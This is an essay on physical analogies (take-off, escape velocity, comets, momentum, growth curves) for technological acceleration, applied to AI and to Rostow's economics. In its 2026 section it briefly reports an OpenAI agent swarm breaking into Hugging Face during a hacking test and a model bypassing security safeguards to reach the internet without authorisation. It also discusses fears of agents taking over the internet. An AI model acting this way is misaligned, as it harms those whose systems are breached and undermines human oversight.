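# Take-off, escape velocity and other physical analogies for technological acceleration

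## What a physical analogy carries over, and the shapes of growth

Writers often describe fast-changing technology in terms borrowed from physics and flight. They have compared it to a falling comet, an aircraft leaving the ground, a rocket at escape velocity, a nuclear chain reaction and a singularity. Each comparison uses a physical system (the source) to describe something else (the target), which may be a single technology or a whole economy. Writers now apply much of this language to artificial intelligence. On June 10, 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, opened his essay *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

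Those ten words combine two analogies that do not fit together well. An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from inside which nothing can escape, whereas an aircraft that has taken off can land again. So the sentence could mean that nobody can go back, or that a powered climb has begun with a pilot at the controls. Altman does not make clear which he means in the rest of the essay. He goes on to describe progress as "one smooth curve", but a smooth exponential curve has no distinct starting point. He also grants that using AI tools to build better AI differs from an AI system rewriting its own code unaided. Fortune (2025), covering the essay nine days later, took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, which is at least an event somebody could look for.

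### Whether the words change anyone's mind

The looseness of such phrases matters if they influence what people conclude. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested whether metaphors have this effect, though on a subject far from AI. They gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in the invented city of Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it; the crime figures were identical. Readers of the beast version leaned towards catching and jailing criminals, while readers of the virus version leaned towards addressing root causes such as poverty and poor education.

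The same researchers then reduced the metaphor to one noun, "beast" or "virus", and the proposals of 347 people recruited online still differed depending on the noun. The difference disappeared when 312 people saw the word only in a vocabulary task and then read a paragraph without the metaphor. When people had to choose which aspect of the problem to investigate, the metaphor affected their choice if it was in the opening sentence but not if it was in the closing one. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor works by organising the information people read after it. Participants attributed their answers to the crime statistics. A follow-up, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013), found an effect even when people chose from a ready-made list of policies.

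Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated the list version with added controls. They included a neutral text that called crime a "problem" and versions without the paragraph's other figurative phrases, such as the city's "defense systems have weakened". In two of their four experiments, they also asked for people's views both before and after the reading. Reading about crime moved people towards enforcement, but the metaphor made no difference. The first three experiments had roughly a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but under 30 per cent of detecting a small one. Steen and colleagues therefore ran a fourth with enough participants to detect a small effect, at least 967 by their calculation, and found none. A year later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion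 Landscape*, reported that public opinion about crime had shifted, making older materials unreliable, and that the metaphors still had an influence in two new experiments.

The disagreement seems to be over a small effect that appears with some study materials and not others. Neither group tested "takeoff" or "explosion", so these studies give little support for the claim that either word alone influences public judgement about AI.

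The case for concern is stronger in law and policy, where a comparison can determine which rules apply. Matthijs Maas makes this case in *AI is Like…*, a 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI that follows metaphors through five stages, from what engineers choose to build to how courts rule. For example, the US military treated the internet as a "space", a domain of conflict like land and sea, which widened its role in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command. Chatbots raise a similar problem under Section 230, the US law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. A court might extend some of that protection to a chatbot's maker if it likens the chatbot to a search engine, but might not if it treats the chatbot as a provider of content. Nobody can rerun these cases with a different word, but the route from metaphor to consequence is easier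 to follow than in the crime experiments.

Maas also collected 55 analogies for AI and sorted them by whether they concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, what they use it for, or what side effects it has. The list includes the brain, the tool, the alien, the nuclear weapon and the new electricity, but not takeoff, explosion or escape velocity. A later overview of the field, Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies* (2025), points to an eight-category scheme for language that treats AI as human, which also concerns what people take AI to be. Analogies for how AI changes over time need a different kind of test.

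### What maps from source to target

In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), the psychologist Dedre Gentner explains what a comparison needs to carry information. She separates attributes, which belong to a single object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between objects (the planet revolves around the sun). Someone who draws an analogy discards the attributes and tries to keep the relations. A battery is like a reservoir because both store potential energy and release it to power something else, and their great difference in size doesn't weaken the analogy.

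An analogy carries over only some relations. When people compare the atom with the solar system, they carry over "the sun is more massive than the planet" but not "the sun is hotter than the planet", although the two statements have the same form. Gentner attributes this to systematicity, people's preference for relations that belong to a connected system. One law connects mass, attraction, distance and revolution, so weakening the attraction changes the distance, but temperature is not part of that law. At the other extreme, some comparisons share attributes but no relations, such as "a sunflower looks like the sun". Gentner calls these mere appearance matches and thinks their explanatory power is sharply limited.

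A rising line on a chart looks like a climbing aircraft, but this is a mere appearance match until somebody says what in the technology corresponds to lift and what corresponds to weight. Altman's essay has a less obvious case. He writes that the economic value of AI has started a "flywheel" of compounding data centre construction. A real flywheel stores the energy a motor gives it and then slows down through friction. It lacks the relation he wants, in which output feeds back into input, though business writers commonly use the word in his sense.

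There is some reason to expect popular analogies to be of this kind. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which people had to argue about a scenario and could draw on well-known films they had seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. Seventy per cent used the film when the scenario resembled it on the surface, compared with 30 per cent when only the underlying structure matched. Gentner also insists that an analogy provides candidate inferences about the target, which people still have to check against what they know of it.

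The philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts, which helps keep track of that checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates them with the model of a gas as a crowd of billiard balls. The positive analogy is what molecules and balls share, such as mass. The negative analogy is what they don't share, such as colour, which only the balls have. The neutral analogy is what nobody yet knows to be shared or not, such as whether molecules scatter off one another with the same cross-section as balls do. The neutral part makes an analogy useful in research because it lists things to find out.

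Two eighteenth-century arguments, both discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, show how much it matters whether a known law connects the similarities to the conclusion. In 1785 Thomas Reid observed that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in several cases have moons, and he thought it not unreasonable that they had inhabitants too. He listed many similarities but had no law connecting them with life. In 1769 Joseph Priestley started from a single similarity. There is no electrical influence inside a hollow charged sphere, just as there is no gravitational force inside a hollow shell of uniform density. The absence of gravitational force follows from gravity's inverse-square law, so he suggested that electric charges obey an inverse-square law too, which anyone with the right apparatus could test. A testable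 analogy can be useful even if it turns out to be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tiny tuning forks and searched the light they emit for harmonic patterns, but quantum theory eventually provided a quite different explanation.

### Four questions for an analogy of motion

Four questions cover most of the relations that matter when technology is compared to a moving or exploding thing. What is the threshold past which the process behaves differently in kind, for example by sustaining itself? What drives the motion? What happens afterwards? Can anyone steer or stop it?

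For an aircraft, the threshold is the speed at which the wings produce more lift than the aircraft weighs. Fuel-burning engines drive it, and it climbs and then levels off under a pilot's control throughout. For an event horizon, the threshold is a place, gravity pulls things across it, and nothing that crosses can steer back out. Anyone who applies both analogies to AI in 2025 therefore contradicts themselves about whether turning back is possible.

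Asking these questions about the target instead shows which parts of Altman's claim have content. He names no quantity whose value marks the start of the takeoff, but he says much more about what drives it: researchers use AI to speed up AI research, revenue pays for more data centres, and robots may one day build robots. The research loop is called recursive self-improvement, which means AI systems doing part or all of the work of making better AI systems. Altman calls the present state a "larval version" of it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term just as broadly, whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it, and whether the gains escalate or fizzle out, so the term alone implies nothing about speed.

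### The growth equation

To say something about speed one has to say how strongly the level of a technology affects its own rate of improvement. The usual way to write this down, which Ord and many economists share, is

dA/dt = cA^p

Here A is the level of the technology by some measure, dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, c is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent. When A doubles, the speed of progress also doubles if p = 1, less than doubles if p is below 1, and more than doubles if p is above 1.

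Two systems that obey the same equation, such as a swinging pendulum and an oscillating electric circuit, have what Hesse calls a formal analogy. Bacteria, money at interest and perhaps AI research are formally analogous because the same growth equation describes them, whatever they are made of.

If A starts at 1, the solution for p = 1 is A = e^(ct). This is exponential growth, and its doubling time is constant. For any other p the solution is

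A = [1 + (1 − p)ct]^(1/(1 − p))

With p = 0, A grows in a straight line. With p between 0 and 1, it curves upwards, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With p above 1, growth is hyperbolic, meaning the doubling time shrinks so fast that A becomes infinite at a finite time. This happens at t = 1/((p − 1)c), when the bracket reaches zero, because the exponent outside the bracket is now negative.

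Suppose that c is 0.1 a year. The values of A are then as follows.

| Year | p = 1/2 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

The column for p = 2 is easiest to understand through its doublings. A takes 5 years to go from 1 to 2, then 2.5 years to reach 4, then 1.25 years to reach 8. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on adds up to 10, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. With p = 1, every doubling takes 6.9 years. No real technology becomes infinite, so the p = 2 formula must stop being a good description at some time before year 10, but the equation does not show when.

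Even with an exponent above 1, dramatic growth may be far off. With p = 1.1 and the same c, the formula still reaches infinity, but not until year 100, and at year 9 A is 2.57, compared with 2.46 for the exponential. After one year, all three columns of the table are within one per cent of each other. The value of p also depends on the choice of measure. If A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in a straight line, so two people who measure the same technology on different scales can honestly disagree about whether it is speeding up.

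### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

The growth equation has no ceiling in it, and most things that grow do have one. Bacteria run out of food. The simplest correction multiplies exponential growth by the share of room that is left:

dA/dt = cA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling on A. While A is small compared with K, the bracket is nearly 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As A approaches K, the bracket goes to zero and growth stops. The result is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which is steepest when A is K/2.

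With the same starting point and the same c, and a ceiling of 100, the logistic curve reaches 1.64 in year 5 and 2.42 in year 9, while the exponential reaches 1.65 and 2.46. Few measures of a technology are accurate enough to detect a gap of one or two per cent. In practice the curves are even harder to tell apart, because forecasters have to estimate c from the same data. An exponential with c = 0.0985 instead of 0.1 stays within about 0.1 per cent of this S-curve for the first nine years. Yet by year 46 the S-curve has reached 50 and begun to flatten, while the original exponential has reached 99 and is still doubling every seven years.

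Early data are just as poor a guide to the ceiling. Raising K from 100 to 1,000 moves the value in year 9 only from 2.42 to 2.46. A forecaster who fits an S-curve to those years can put the plateau almost anywhere, and one who fits an exponential will see no sign of a plateau. Hyperbolic growth, as Ord points out, may also fit well for a while and then run into a limit. Until the bend is visible, an argument for a ceiling has to come from knowledge of the target: how much electricity, data or money the next doubling needs, and whether anyone can supply it.

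## Comets, momentum, trajectories and brakes

The growth equation describes how fast a technology changes. An analogy with a moving body adds a claim about what drives the technology and where it is going. The American historian Henry Adams drew an early and unusually explicit analogy of this kind in *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography that he dated 1904. He wanted a numerical law of history, and he showed enough of his working for readers to check it.

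### Adams and the comet of 1843

Adams began with the world's coal output, which he measured by the power put to use. By that measure, output doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900, or about 64-fold overall. Part of this increase came from better engines, which he estimated got three to four times as much power from each ton in 1900 as in 1840. His numbers therefore imply that the tonnage grew only 16- to 21-fold, doubling every 14 or 15 years.

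Adams's second example was the ocean steamer. In 1905 a traveller could cross the Atlantic on a ship with 30,000 horsepower. Adams halved that figure for each decade back to 1835 and got 234 horsepower. His arithmetic is correct, but he did not compare the result with the engine of any ship of 1835.

For the years before 1820 he had no statistics. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, then extended a uniform rate back to 1400 "to save trouble". He then proposed a different rule, the "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's. He admitted that any other formula would do as well and said that this one was simple and convenient. A ten-year doubling time multiplies a quantity by 1,024 every century, whereas repeated squaring takes it from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million over successive centuries.

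Adams paired these numbers with the image of the great comet of 1843, which fell almost straight towards the sun, swung round it and flew back out. He compared the human mind to the comet and the forces of nature to the sun. Gravity drives a comet, nothing on board can steer it, and it slows down again after its closest approach to the sun. Adams cared mostly about the lack of steering. He wrote that a law of acceleration would not relax to suit human convenience, and that resistance to superior mass was "futile and fatal".

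A comet's fall does have an exact mathematical form, which Adams did not work out. Suppose a body starts at rest very far away and falls straight towards the sun. If G is the gravitational constant, M the sun's mass and r the distance, its speed v satisfies v² = 2GM/r, and its acceleration is GM/r². Eliminating r gives

dv/dt = v⁴/(4GM)

This is the growth equation with p = 4, so the fall is hyperbolic until the comet reaches the sun or swings past it. Coal output with a constant doubling time also accelerates, but it follows the equation with p = 1.

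Adams himself found another mismatch. In "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", a January 1909 essay included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, he traced the comet's passage around the sun over a day. It began to turn at five in the morning, passed closest to the sun at half past ten at about 350 miles a second, and by five in the afternoon was on its way back into space. If human thought had followed the same curve, he noted, it would already have rounded the sun and begun its return. The comet also gained speed far too slowly to match society, whose power he reckoned had grown a thousandfold by any physical standard between 1800 and 1900. He concluded that the comet served "only to introduce the problem" and turned to electricity instead.

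### The square roots that end in 1921

In the 1909 essay, Adams divides history into phases, a word he took from the physical chemist Willard Gibbs. Water changes abruptly between ice, liquid and steam, and Adams proposed that human thought also changes abruptly from one phase to the next. He proposed that each phase moves at the square of the speed of the one before, so it should last only the square root of the previous phase's length.

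He dated a Mechanical Phase from 1600, the age of Galileo and Bacon, to 1900. Squaring its 300 years gives 90,000 years for the Religious Phase before it. The square root of 300 is 17.3, which he rounded to 17.5, so the Electric Phase that followed would end in 1917. The square root of 17.5 is about 4.2, and an Ethereal Phase of that length would "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

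Adams also tried a Mechanical Phase of 400 years. The next two phases then last 20 and 4.5 years, and the series ends in about 2025. He called the effect on the last term negligible. The last phase does lengthen by only a few months, but the final date moves by more than a century. The 2025 date comes from assuming that the Mechanical Phase ended in 2000, so it isn't a successful prediction about AI.

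The calculation has a deeper fault. The square root of a length of time depends on the unit in which one measures it, and Adams happened to count in years. Starting from the same 300 years and applying the same rule in other units gives quite different dates:

| Unit of time | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End of the series |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
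| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | about 2205 |

If Adams had measured the phases in months instead of years, thought would have reached its limit more than three years before he finished the essay. A physical law gives the same answer in any units. The series ends in 1921 because Adams stopped naming phases there. In years, the next square roots are about 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2, and they approach one year without falling below it, so the phases could go on forever.

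Physics contributed very little to this beyond vocabulary. Gravitational and electric forces weaken with the square of distance, but neither law implies that the force in one period is the square of the force in the period before. Gibbs's rule is F = C − P + 2, where C is the number of chemical components, P the number of phases present together, and F the number of conditions, such as temperature and pressure, that can vary without one of the phases disappearing. The rule has no term for time, so it cannot be used to date anything. No law connects Adams's squares to his dates, whereas Priestley's analogy between gravity and electricity rested on a known law.

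This was less eccentric than it may now seem. As Burich (1987) explains, physicists had already extended mechanical models to electromagnetism and were sure they would eventually explain light mechanically too. Adams named his last phase after the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light, though Einstein had shown in 1905 that physics could do without it.

It is hard to say exactly how the 1921 forecast failed, because Adams did not specify what anyone would observe. He wrote that thought might settle into a long stationary period or change as surprisingly as water turning to vapour. The coal rate is easier to check. Ten more doublings would have multiplied output a thousandfold by 2000, but the tonnage mined each year rose less than tenfold over the twentieth century. Even with threefold or fourfold gains in engine efficiency, the total increase would be far below a thousandfold.

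Adams knew the weakness of his method. "Images are not arguments, rarely even lead to proof, but the mind craves them," he wrote at the start of the 1904 chapter. His forecast depended on which image he chose, and he had no evidence for choosing one over another. Near the end of the chapter he listed other images and what each would imply. If the mind behaved like an explosive, it would soon return to equilibrium, and if it behaved like a vegetable, it would reach its limits of growth.

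The comet analogy also changed how he described people, because it treats them as matter falling towards the sun. He estimated that the number of minds "engaged in pursuing force" had grown from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, and he called this the truest measure of the force's attraction. But those thousands were scientists and engineers who had chosen their work and were paid to do it.

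### Momentum and trajectories

The historian Thomas Hughes applied the idea of momentum to large technical systems such as electricity networks. In physics, momentum is mass times velocity, and a body with a lot of it is hard to stop or turn. In his analogy, a system's mass consists of its machines and buildings, the money people have invested in it, the skills they have learned and the organisations whose business depends on it. Its velocity is its rate of growth, and its direction is the set of goals that engineers and managers pursue.

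Hughes introduced the idea in a 1969 article on the German chemical industry. Before the First World War, engineers at BASF had learned to run reactions at very high pressure to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen. After the war the firm still had the plants, the specialists and their way of solving problems. It used them to make methanol and then, as part of the larger company IG Farben, to make petrol from coal. This petrol cost far more than petrol from crude oil. By 1933 the company had invested so much in the process that it accepted a guaranteed price and market from the new Nazi government. Years of investment, rather than any law of chemistry, had made the alternatives look worse to the people who made that decision.

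Momentum in this sense builds up with age. Hughes placed his concept between technological determinism, the view that technology shapes society, and social constructivism, the view that society shapes technology. A young system is relatively easy to redirect, but it exerts more influence on the society around it as it gets older. Hughes's example of an old system that still changed direction was the American car industry, which moved towards smaller, more efficient cars after 1970 under pressure from several sides at once, including fuel prices, foreign competitors and regulators.

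Technological systems are hard to stop, as the momentum analogy suggests, but unlike a body in empty space, they need constant effort to keep going. An electricity network loses its momentum within months if nobody pays the staff, maintains the lines or lends to the company. Even when the system seems to be coasting, thousands of people are renewing it every day, so an investigator can ask who they are and what would make them stop.

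In 1977 the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter wrote of "natural trajectories", paths of improvement that engineers follow because they share a sense of what is feasible and worth trying. The DC-3 airliner of the 1930s, for example, had a metal skin, low wings and piston engines, and for about two decades afterwards aircraft designers mainly made better and larger versions of that kind of aeroplane.

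Giovanni Dosi made the definition more precise in 1982 by borrowing the term "paradigm" from Thomas Kuhn's history of science. A technological paradigm is a shared pattern for solving selected problems, based on selected scientific principles and materials. A trajectory is the ordinary problem-solving within a paradigm, and progress along it means better trade-offs between the qualities that matter within the paradigm, such as an engine's power and weight. Engineers working within a paradigm may overlook other routes, and abandoning it can mean starting again almost from nothing.

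Launch speed, gravity and air resistance determine the trajectory of a thrown stone. Habits of design, training and investment sustain Dosi's technological trajectories, which have no equivalent of gravity. They can therefore end when engineers adopt a new paradigm, as aircraft designers did with the jet engine.

### Moore's law and the people who kept it

Critics have objected that both terms make change look self-propelled. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made this objection in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his study of missile guidance, and in *Knowing Machines* (1996). He argued that a trajectory is an institution that continues partly because people have an interest in its continuing and partly because they expect it to continue and plan accordingly. Missile guidance became steadily more accurate because armed forces paid for accuracy. Airlines used the same kind of instrument, but an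 error of about one nautical mile per hour of flight was good enough for them, so manufacturers worked on cost and reliability instead. If greater accuracy had been the technology's natural direction, both groups of engineers should have pursued it.

Moore's law is the best-known case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised the expected period to two years. Chips take years to develop, so a designer has to guess what rivals will be selling by the time a new chip is ready, and a maker of production equipment has to guess which machines chip companies will need. When they all base their guesses on Moore's law, they aim for the same date, and a firm that plans for slower progress expects to lose its customers. Firms helped make the prediction come true by planning around it, and from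 the 1990s the industry published joint roadmaps that set out which problems had to be solved by which year.

Belief alone could not have sustained Moore's law. Chip makers also expected processors' clock speeds to keep rising, but around 2005 those speeds levelled off at a few gigahertz because faster chips ran too hot. Physics limits what a shared plan can achieve, and within those limits the plan influences what firms attempt and when. Moore's law held partly because it was physically possible and partly because firms planned around it, and it is hard to tell from the record how much each contributed.

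People can also protect such a law by changing what it means. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claimed that AI's cognitive abilities had shown a "smooth, unyielding increase" behind the swings in public opinion. Glenn Lockwood, in notes on the essay, compared this with the way people had reinterpreted Moore's law to ensure its survival. If a trend is said to be irregular in the short term and smooth only over longer periods, almost any single disappointment is consistent with it. People can test such a claim only if it has a fixed measure and a fixed period.

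Hughes had an answer to MacKenzie's objection. He wrote in 1987 that even mature systems do not become autonomous, and in his examples he named the engineers, managers and officials who kept them going. They disagree less about the facts than about whether readers will remember those people when they see the word "momentum". MacKenzie seems right when the word is used loosely. It explains something when a writer can list the investments and interests that make up the mass. Without that list, "AI has momentum" means little more than that AI has been advancing.

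Amodei's January essay uses the looser kind of wording. He described AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable", and wrote that humanity was about to be handed almost unimaginable power. He left out who would hand it over, although his own company is one of the few developing such systems. He treated the arrival of this power as inevitable but not the outcome, since most of the essay is about how to survive the passage.

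### Pacing the frontier

During 2026, metaphors of motion shifted from speed to brakes. In June, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro suggested temporarily slowing development of the most capable models to give society time to adapt. They thought that chip factories, power grids and bandwidth, all of which people have to finance and build, might limit progress. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* also reports objections from David Sacks, a former adviser to President Trump, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus. Sacks complained that Anthropic issued warnings and then raced ahead. Marcus called the proposal "cost-free" rhetoric about an option that the company did not plan to take.

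An open letter in July, "Pacing the Frontier", introduced a phrase that others took up. The same month, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By August 19, Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, was describing the frontier as "sort of paused". He compared the situation to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down behind a safety car and may not overtake. He noted that the comparison fails because AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. AI also had no equivalent of the race officials who show the flag and can punish drivers who ignore it.

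Amodei took up the phrase on September 12 in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what badly aligned agents might do if they were more capable. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. The 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense to him, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment from the models of that time. He argued that spending an extra year or two studying current models could greatly reduce the risk.

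His plan had three steps:

- companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law requires it
- democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. He added that pacing did not mean halting training. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reported that Sam Altman said OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators and that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right".

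Trump rejected a proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's commentary *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The commentary also quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which saw the proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. Later in September, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. He signed a voluntary accord on safety controls with six technology companies that month, but it did not limit the speed of AI development.

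Some companies slowed down anyway. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it delayed training its most powerful models after one of them bypassed security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Anthropic delayed training without an incident of that kind. On November 30 Amodei announced that the company had postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* adds that Anthropic used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

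The delay counts against the strong form of Marcus's charge, since Anthropic did take a costly option in the month of its stock market debut. It does not settle whether the slowdown was a safety measure or a strategic retreat, a question raised in EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026). Six weeks at one company is also too little to show that the whole industry has slowed.

### How strong the brakes are

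Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes laws to accompany the voluntary steps, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it to improve later models. The Straits Times reports that the recommended wait is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself and said it might lengthen the period.

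As a rough calculation, suppose a company needs 120 days to develop each new model and starts on the next one at once. A wait of 14 days lengthens the cycle by at most 12 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days by at most 50 to 75 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If AI assistance shortened the cycle to 30 days, however, a 14-day wait would add up to 47 per cent. A fixed wait therefore has little effect on a slow feedback loop, but the effect grows as the loop speeds up. The wait also sets a minimum interval between generations, whereas hyperbolic growth would eventually require that interval to keep shrinking towards zero unless each generation also brought a larger improvement.

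"Speed limit" is thus a better description of the rule than "brake". To be useful, a motion metaphor needs a quantity and somebody who can check it. Here the quantity is the number of days between finishing a model and using it to develop the next one. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators in the autumn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed that commitment but judged that the laboratories had not given the full employee-like access they had promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

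In *People must remain in control of the future*, also published on November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting a different quantity, the capability of superintelligence relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they suggested basing thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, together with other tests. A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI would publish its own perplexity figures over time. Altman wrote that he loved technological acceleration "but I love people more". Seventeen months earlier he had written that the world was past the event horizon, whereas a proposal to limit superintelligence assumes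 that developers can still turn back.

These events show that people set the pace at each company. Executives moved the start of a training run by weeks, a kind of control that passengers on Adams's comet would not have. Control over the industry as a whole is much weaker. OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others towards better safety practices, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz replies that such a company draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to safety.

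Hughes's concept of momentum describes this situation fairly well. Investors, customers, rival firms and governments each have reasons to keep the system growing, so a company that slows down puts itself at a disadvantage while the others carry on. These interests make slowing down hard, but governments can change some of them. Lotz expects a shift in the balance of power in Washington, where calls for new restrictions are growing. But legislation is slow, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei gave this as his reason for wanting companies to set standards together in the meantime.

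Amodei himself still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons concern both feasibility and desirability: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. Mowshowitz asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party, including China, took part. If so, the obstacle is coordination, and treaties and verification could in principle reduce it. If not, he is choosing to keep going, and the industry's momentum is not the reason.

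## Rostow's take-off into sustained growth

The American economic historian W. W. Rostow used "take-off" for the point when an economy that has barely grown for centuries begins to grow. Momentum doesn't explain this change, though it may explain why a large, growing system is hard to stop. *Historical growth modelling* traces the term "take-off" to Rostow's 1952 book *The Process of Economic Growth*, where it meant an increase in the volume and productivity of investment that led to a lasting rise in income per head. He expanded the idea in a 1956 article, "The Take-Off into Self-Sustained Growth". In *The Stages of Economic Growth*, Rostow (1960) made it the third of five stages through which he thought societies pass as they modernise. He subtitled the book *A Non-Communist Manifesto* and offered it as an alternative to Karl Marx's account of history.

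At a given wing angle, an aircraft's lift grows with the square of its speed, so at half its take-off speed it has only a quarter of the lift it needs. A heavier aircraft has to reach a higher speed before the runway runs out. Once an aircraft is in the air, its engines still have to overcome drag. If they stop, it can glide for a while but will come down.

### Five stages and three tests

Rostow's stages are:

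1. In a traditional society, output per head has a ceiling, because people either lack modern science or do not apply it regularly.
2. During the preconditions for take-off, investors build transport links, farmers become more productive, banks appear and a centralised national state takes shape.
3. During the take-off, which lasts about two decades, modern industry comes to dominate the economy and growth becomes its "normal condition".
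4. During the drive to maturity, the economy invests 10 to 20 per cent of its income and spreads modern methods far beyond the industries that led the take-off.
5. In the age of high mass-consumption, the leading industries make cars, household appliances and other consumer goods.

Britain was the first country to complete the second stage, the preconditions for take-off. Rostow thought that elsewhere the preconditions usually developed after an intrusion by a more advanced power persuaded local leaders that they had to modernise to avoid further humiliation.

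Deaver (1970), in *An Empirical Examination of W. W. Rostow's Historical Stages of Economic Development*, quotes Rostow's three conditions for a take-off, all of which must be met. Productive investment must rise from 5 per cent of national income or less to over 10 per cent. At least one substantial manufacturing sector must grow quickly. The country must also have, or soon acquire, political and social institutions that spread the expansion and keep it going. A feedback loop connects the three. The owners of new industries reinvest much of their profit in new plant. Their demand for workers, services and supplies also helps other industries expand, which raises incomes and allows more saving.

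He also gave dates. The dates for maturity come from Rostow (1959), an article that shares its title, *The Stages of Economic Growth*, with the book.

| Country | Take-off | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | two decades after 1783 | 1850 |
| United States | several decades before 1860 | 1900 |
| France | several decades before 1860 | 1910 |
| Germany | 1850 to 1875 | 1910 |
| Japan | 1875 to 1900 | 1940 |
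| Russia and Canada | about 1890 to 1914 | 1950 |
| India and China | from the 1950s | no date given |

Cotton textiles led the take-off in Britain, and railways led it in the United States, France, Germany, Canada and Russia. Each country reached maturity about sixty years after its take-off began. In the article, Rostow called this regularity an oddity and admitted he had no argument or evidence to explain it. In the book, he suggested that sixty years of compound interest and three generations of living with growth might explain it.

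### Where the 10 per cent comes from

The investment test is based on a growth model that Roy Harrod and Evsey Domar had developed separately. The model's main component is the capital-output ratio, which Economics Online's *Linear growth theories* describes as the amount of new capital an economy needs to create a given amount of output. In this model, the annual growth rate of output equals the share of income invested divided by that ratio.

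Rostow's example used a capital-output ratio of 3.5 and a population growing by 1 per cent a year. Output then has to grow by 1 per cent a year to keep income per head level, which requires investing 3.5 per cent of income. To raise income per head by 2 per cent a year, output has to grow by 3 per cent, which requires investing 10.5 per cent. The same method gives the growth implied by his investment rates of 5 and 10 per cent.

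| Share of income invested | Growth of output | Growth per head | Time for income per head to double |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5% | 1.0% | 0% | never |
| 5% | 1.4% | 0.4% | about 160 years |
| 10% | 2.9% | 1.9% | about 38 years |
| 10.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% | about 35 years |

Doubling the investment share from 5 to 10 per cent makes income per head grow more than four times as fast, because population growth subtracts the same amount from income growth in both cases. This explains why Rostow cared about that rise.

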